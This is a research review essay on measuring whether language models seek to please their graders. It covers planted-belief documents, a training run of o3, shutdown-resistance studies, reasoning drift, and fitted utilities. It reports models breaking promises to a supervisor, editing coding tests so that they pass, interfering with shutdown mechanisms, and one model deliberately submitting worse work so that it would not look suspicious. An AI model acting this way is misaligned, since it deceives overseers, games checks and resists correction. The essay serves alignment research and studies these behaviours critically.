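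Højmark and colleagues first fixed the models' beliefs by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards programs that build a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, while users prefer an explicit loop. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither style is better, and the documents describe only the preferences, not a model acting on them, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. If the model's goal is to please the grader, the first copy should use more comprehensions than the second, and if its goal is to please users, the first copy should use fewer.

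The documents need to describe the preferences of both parties. In an earlier version, they described only one party's. A model that had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model whose goal is to help users could similarly infer that they like whatever the grader rewards, unless the documents say that users want the opposite.

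The researchers compare the copies in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent cannot go much lower or higher. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 percent and a rise from 95 to 98 percent are both increases of about 1.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and separate checks showed that this version had learned its planted goal less robustly than the other two. Training had also moved the measurement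 in the right direction. These points are reasonable, but they show that the method is better at detecting changes in a model's leanings than at identifying the party it favors most.

### Results across a training run

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that included no safety training. If this kind of training teaches a model to please its grader, the gap in the grader's favor should widen from stage to stage. Contests between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws) should change much less. The researchers needed 36 fine-tuned models for each stage, one for each combination of three features of programming style, six pairs of parties and two directions.

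Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap widened in all three contests that involved the grader and changed comparatively little in the other three. The increase was pronounced on two of the four main sets but smaller on the other two, where the evidence was mixed. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the tasks in those two sets prompt less reward-seeking, or that models recall the documents less often while doing them, but they say they don't know.

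Another experiment used honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
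|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty restrained the late model, but learning that the leadership demanded honesty barely did, since the resulting rate of 87 percent is close to the model's rate before it had read any of the documents. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

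Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with rewards for passing coding tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the tests. If this cheating reflects a general drive to please the grader, the cheating versions should respond more strongly than the original models to documents about what the grader likes, even though the documents never mention editing tests. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

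### Other readings, and a failed replication

These predictions could have failed, since the gap might have stayed flat across the run or grown equally for every pair of parties. Equal growth would have fit the most obvious rival explanation, that later versions of o3 absorb documents better, because better absorption should have widened the gaps between users and leadership too.

A more specific difference in memory is harder to exclude. In one published transcript, the late model recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones. A model that has spent months being graded may think about graders more often, and so remember more about them, without caring more about pleasing them. An experimenter could check whether the gap also widens in runs where the model recalls both preferences before acting.

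The measurement also doesn't show why a model tries to please the grader. One model may value approval for its own sake, and another may seek it so that training won't alter some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The two models should behave differently when they believe that no grader can affect them any longer. That situation matters most to people worried about Hubinger's scenario, and it is the hardest to simulate convincingly.

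Anthropic's "persona selection model" offers a different account. It treats a language model as an author or actor that can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. On this view, a goal such as pleasing graders may belong to the character, and the invented documents might work by changing which character the model portrays. This account needs a way to predict the character in advance, because an investigator who picks one after reading the answers can always find a character who would have given them.

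Højmark and colleagues studied one reinforcement learning run of one family of models. In a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Højmark and colleagues had already warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to find documents that worked. They were right, but the hypothesis becomes too hard to falsify if successes count in its favor while failures are blamed only on the documents. Someone could test the documents by planting a goal, that is, by training a version of Olmo to please its grader and checking whether the documents reveal this. If they do, the negative result for the ordinary Olmo is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't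 always produce reward-seekers.

### Interference with shutdown

The debate about shutdown began when models interfered with a mechanism for switching them off, a behavior nobody had deliberately instilled. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a post about experiments by Palisade Research, described this behavior. The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish a simple task.

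Some readers attributed the interference with shutdown to a drive for self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a more ordinary explanation. The reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers changed the prompt to state clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the interference stopped.

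This result refutes the idea that the model had a desire to survive strong enough to override clear instructions, but it leaves open a weaker desire that affects behavior only when the instructions are ambiguous. Unclear instructions also don't obviously explain everything Schlatter and colleagues saw. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the message in which a developer sets the rules for a conversation. A model that was simply trying to work out whose wishes came first should, if anything, have been more likely to obey the instruction there.

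There is also a third possibility, which is that the model acts as if a hidden grader will score the finished task. Suppose for simplicity that each motive is strong and acts alone. The three then make different predictions:

| Situation | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Pleasing a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says that allowing shutdown comes first | Interfere | Comply | Comply |
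| Shutdown will come only after the task is done | Interfere | Comply | Comply |
| The task is unfinished, and documents have taught the model that graders reward allowing shutdown | Interfere | Interfere | Comply |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, which corresponds to the first row, separates self-preservation from the other two motives but can't separate those two from each other. The test in the third row could do so by combining the shutdown experiment with Højmark and colleagues' method.

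### What models write about their motives

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives investigators evidence they don't have for a dung fly or a patch of cortex. This evidence seems to offer a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which covers only behavior. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment on promises, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, considered how it would probably be graded, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on an early version of Claude Mythos that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

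Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues have warned against relying on such passages. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers reported remarkable conversations with the apes, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs had followed prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and his colleagues saw some of the same weaknesses in the AI research, including a readiness to attribute human traits, a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of clear hypotheses and control conditions.

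Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts for effect. Their main conclusions rest instead on comparing rates of behavior between copies of a model that differ only in what they have read. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were similarly careful with the model's written reasoning. They used it to form a hypothesis about its motive, then tested the hypothesis by changing the instructions.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influences its actions. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so some of those actions occurred without any mention of a grader. A model may also write at length about a grader and then do something that doesn't clearly follow from that reasoning. Readers still have to decide which of several stated considerations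 led to the model's action.

Training can also make the reasoning harder to read. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied why models sometimes reason in seemingly nonsensical language after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Because such training rewards the answer, a model that came to write "lantern" wherever it used to write "grader", and still reached the same answers, would earn the same reward, though a reader searching for thoughts about graders would find none. Koller proves that this kind of training permits unlimited drift, while training on examples of good reasoning does not. In his experiments, drift arose on new kinds of problem that the original model could not already solve. He also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, and suggests that more readable reasoning will therefore reduce performance at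 the frontier.

Investigators can look for motives in a network's internal activity instead. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's because a network could represent its grader without using the representation. The intervention shows that information about the grader influenced the model's behavior, though a model may use such information to work out what the task is as well as to win approval.

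### Utilities fitted to choices

Researchers specify less in advance when they fit a goal to a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then looked for a utility (a score for each outcome) that would account for the answers. They found that the choices of more capable models were more consistent and fitted a utility better. Some of the utilities were disturbing, including one that seemed to place more value on the lives of people from some countries than on those of people from others.

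The models' choices varied from one trial to the next, so the researchers used a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome fluctuates around an average. If the fluctuations are equally large for all outcomes, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((U_A − U_B)/s)

where U_A and U_B are the average utilities, s measures the fluctuations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that a model chooses A over B 84 percent of the time and B over C 84 percent of the time. Each difference in utility is then equal to s, so A and C differ by 2s, and the model should choose A over C 98 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues let the size of the fluctuations differ between outcomes, which makes the prediction less precise, but A should still beat C at least 84 percent of the time. A rate of 60 percent would refute the claim that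 these choices come from any stable utility of this form.

A fitted utility can fail to match a model's choices, and it becomes easier to refute as the number of outcomes grows. With a hundred outcomes, it has about 200 free parameters, an average and a spread for each outcome, but there are 4,950 pairs to compare. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore a real discovery about how these models answer this kind of question.

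Critics doubt that the preferences are stable when the question changes. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that surveys of language models' cultural values could give different results when their format changed slightly. The same worry applies to forced choices, because a model that is nearly indifferent between two outcomes still has to pick one, and a slight but consistent lean in its answers can look like a strong preference. Offering a "no preference" option would help distinguish near-indifference from a strong preference.

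A model's utilities may depend on context, as people's do, but utilities that must be refitted for each way of asking can't predict the answers when the questions are asked in a new way. A more demanding test would fit the utilities to one set of questions, then use them to predict what the model does while carrying out a task, when nobody asks about its preferences. Only its behavior on the task would show that it pursues the outcomes it ranks highly.

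### Predicting which goals training favors

All these investigations start from a trained model and try to infer its goal. A theory that predicted the goal from the training would keep investigators from choosing the goal afterward. Several researchers have used the mathematics of evolution to try to develop such a theory.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. A trait is any measurable feature of a model's answers. If w is how strongly training favors an answer, relative to the average, and z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, the equation implies that in one round

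change in the trait's frequency = covariance of w and z

Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers begin with a plan. Training multiplies the share of these answers by 1.2 and the share of all others by 0.95, because planned answers are more often correct. The average factor is 1, so the covariance between the factor and planning is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, and the share of answers that begin with a plan rises from 20 to 24 percent. Although the reward is not based on plans, planning spreads because it accompanies correct answers, which are rewarded, much as a gene can spread because it lies beside a useful one.

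Price's full equation has another term, for differences between parents and offspring, which makes it true of any population by definition, so like the free energy principle it can't be wrong. The covariance alone can be wrong, because training a network on one answer also changes its other answers. In an easy first test, on a simulated learner that stored its choices in a table, traits positively correlated with reward increased, traits negatively correlated with it decreased, and the covariance closely matched both changes. Small language models are a harder test because they have no separate entry for each answer.

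Researchers who calculate the covariance between a trait and reward in each training round, and find that it matches the trait's change in that round, have described the change but not predicted it. To predict it, they would have to specify beforehand which traits will accompany reward. *Physics of RL* does this with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse.

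A simplified version shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each training environment either through a habit that works only there or through reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and works everywhere. At first, each habit has 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. Each round of training doubles the weight of reward-seeking and of the habit for that environment. After 20 rounds in a single environment, that habit is still 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. If the 20 rounds take place in 20 different environments, each habit doubles only once but reward-seeking doubles 20 times, which makes it more than 500 times as strong as any of the habits.

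But wanting to help the user also works across environments. In the example with 20 environments, its weight would double 20 times too, so the ratio between it and reward-seeking would not change. Variety alone therefore favors general motives over narrow habits. Which of two general motives becomes stronger depends on their starting weights and on how often the grader rewards something users don't want. Redwood Research's cheating models are consistent with this, since their training rewarded solutions that defeated the purpose of the tests.

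In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They report verifying it on several training setups and hope such measurements will let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

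An experimenter could test the prediction of *Physics of RL* by training copies of one model with the same amount of computation on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, then measuring each copy's reward-seeking with contrastive documents. If the gap in the grader's favor did not grow with the number of environments, the prediction would be wrong for that model. The toy model also makes a more exact prediction, which is easier to refute. The diversity needed for reward-seeking to win should rise as its initial probability falls, and the boundary should be roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The theorist would need to settle how to count environments before training. Otherwise someone could explain the negative result for Olmo 3 by saying its training was not varied enough, even though they could have called the same training varied enough if the result had been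 positive.
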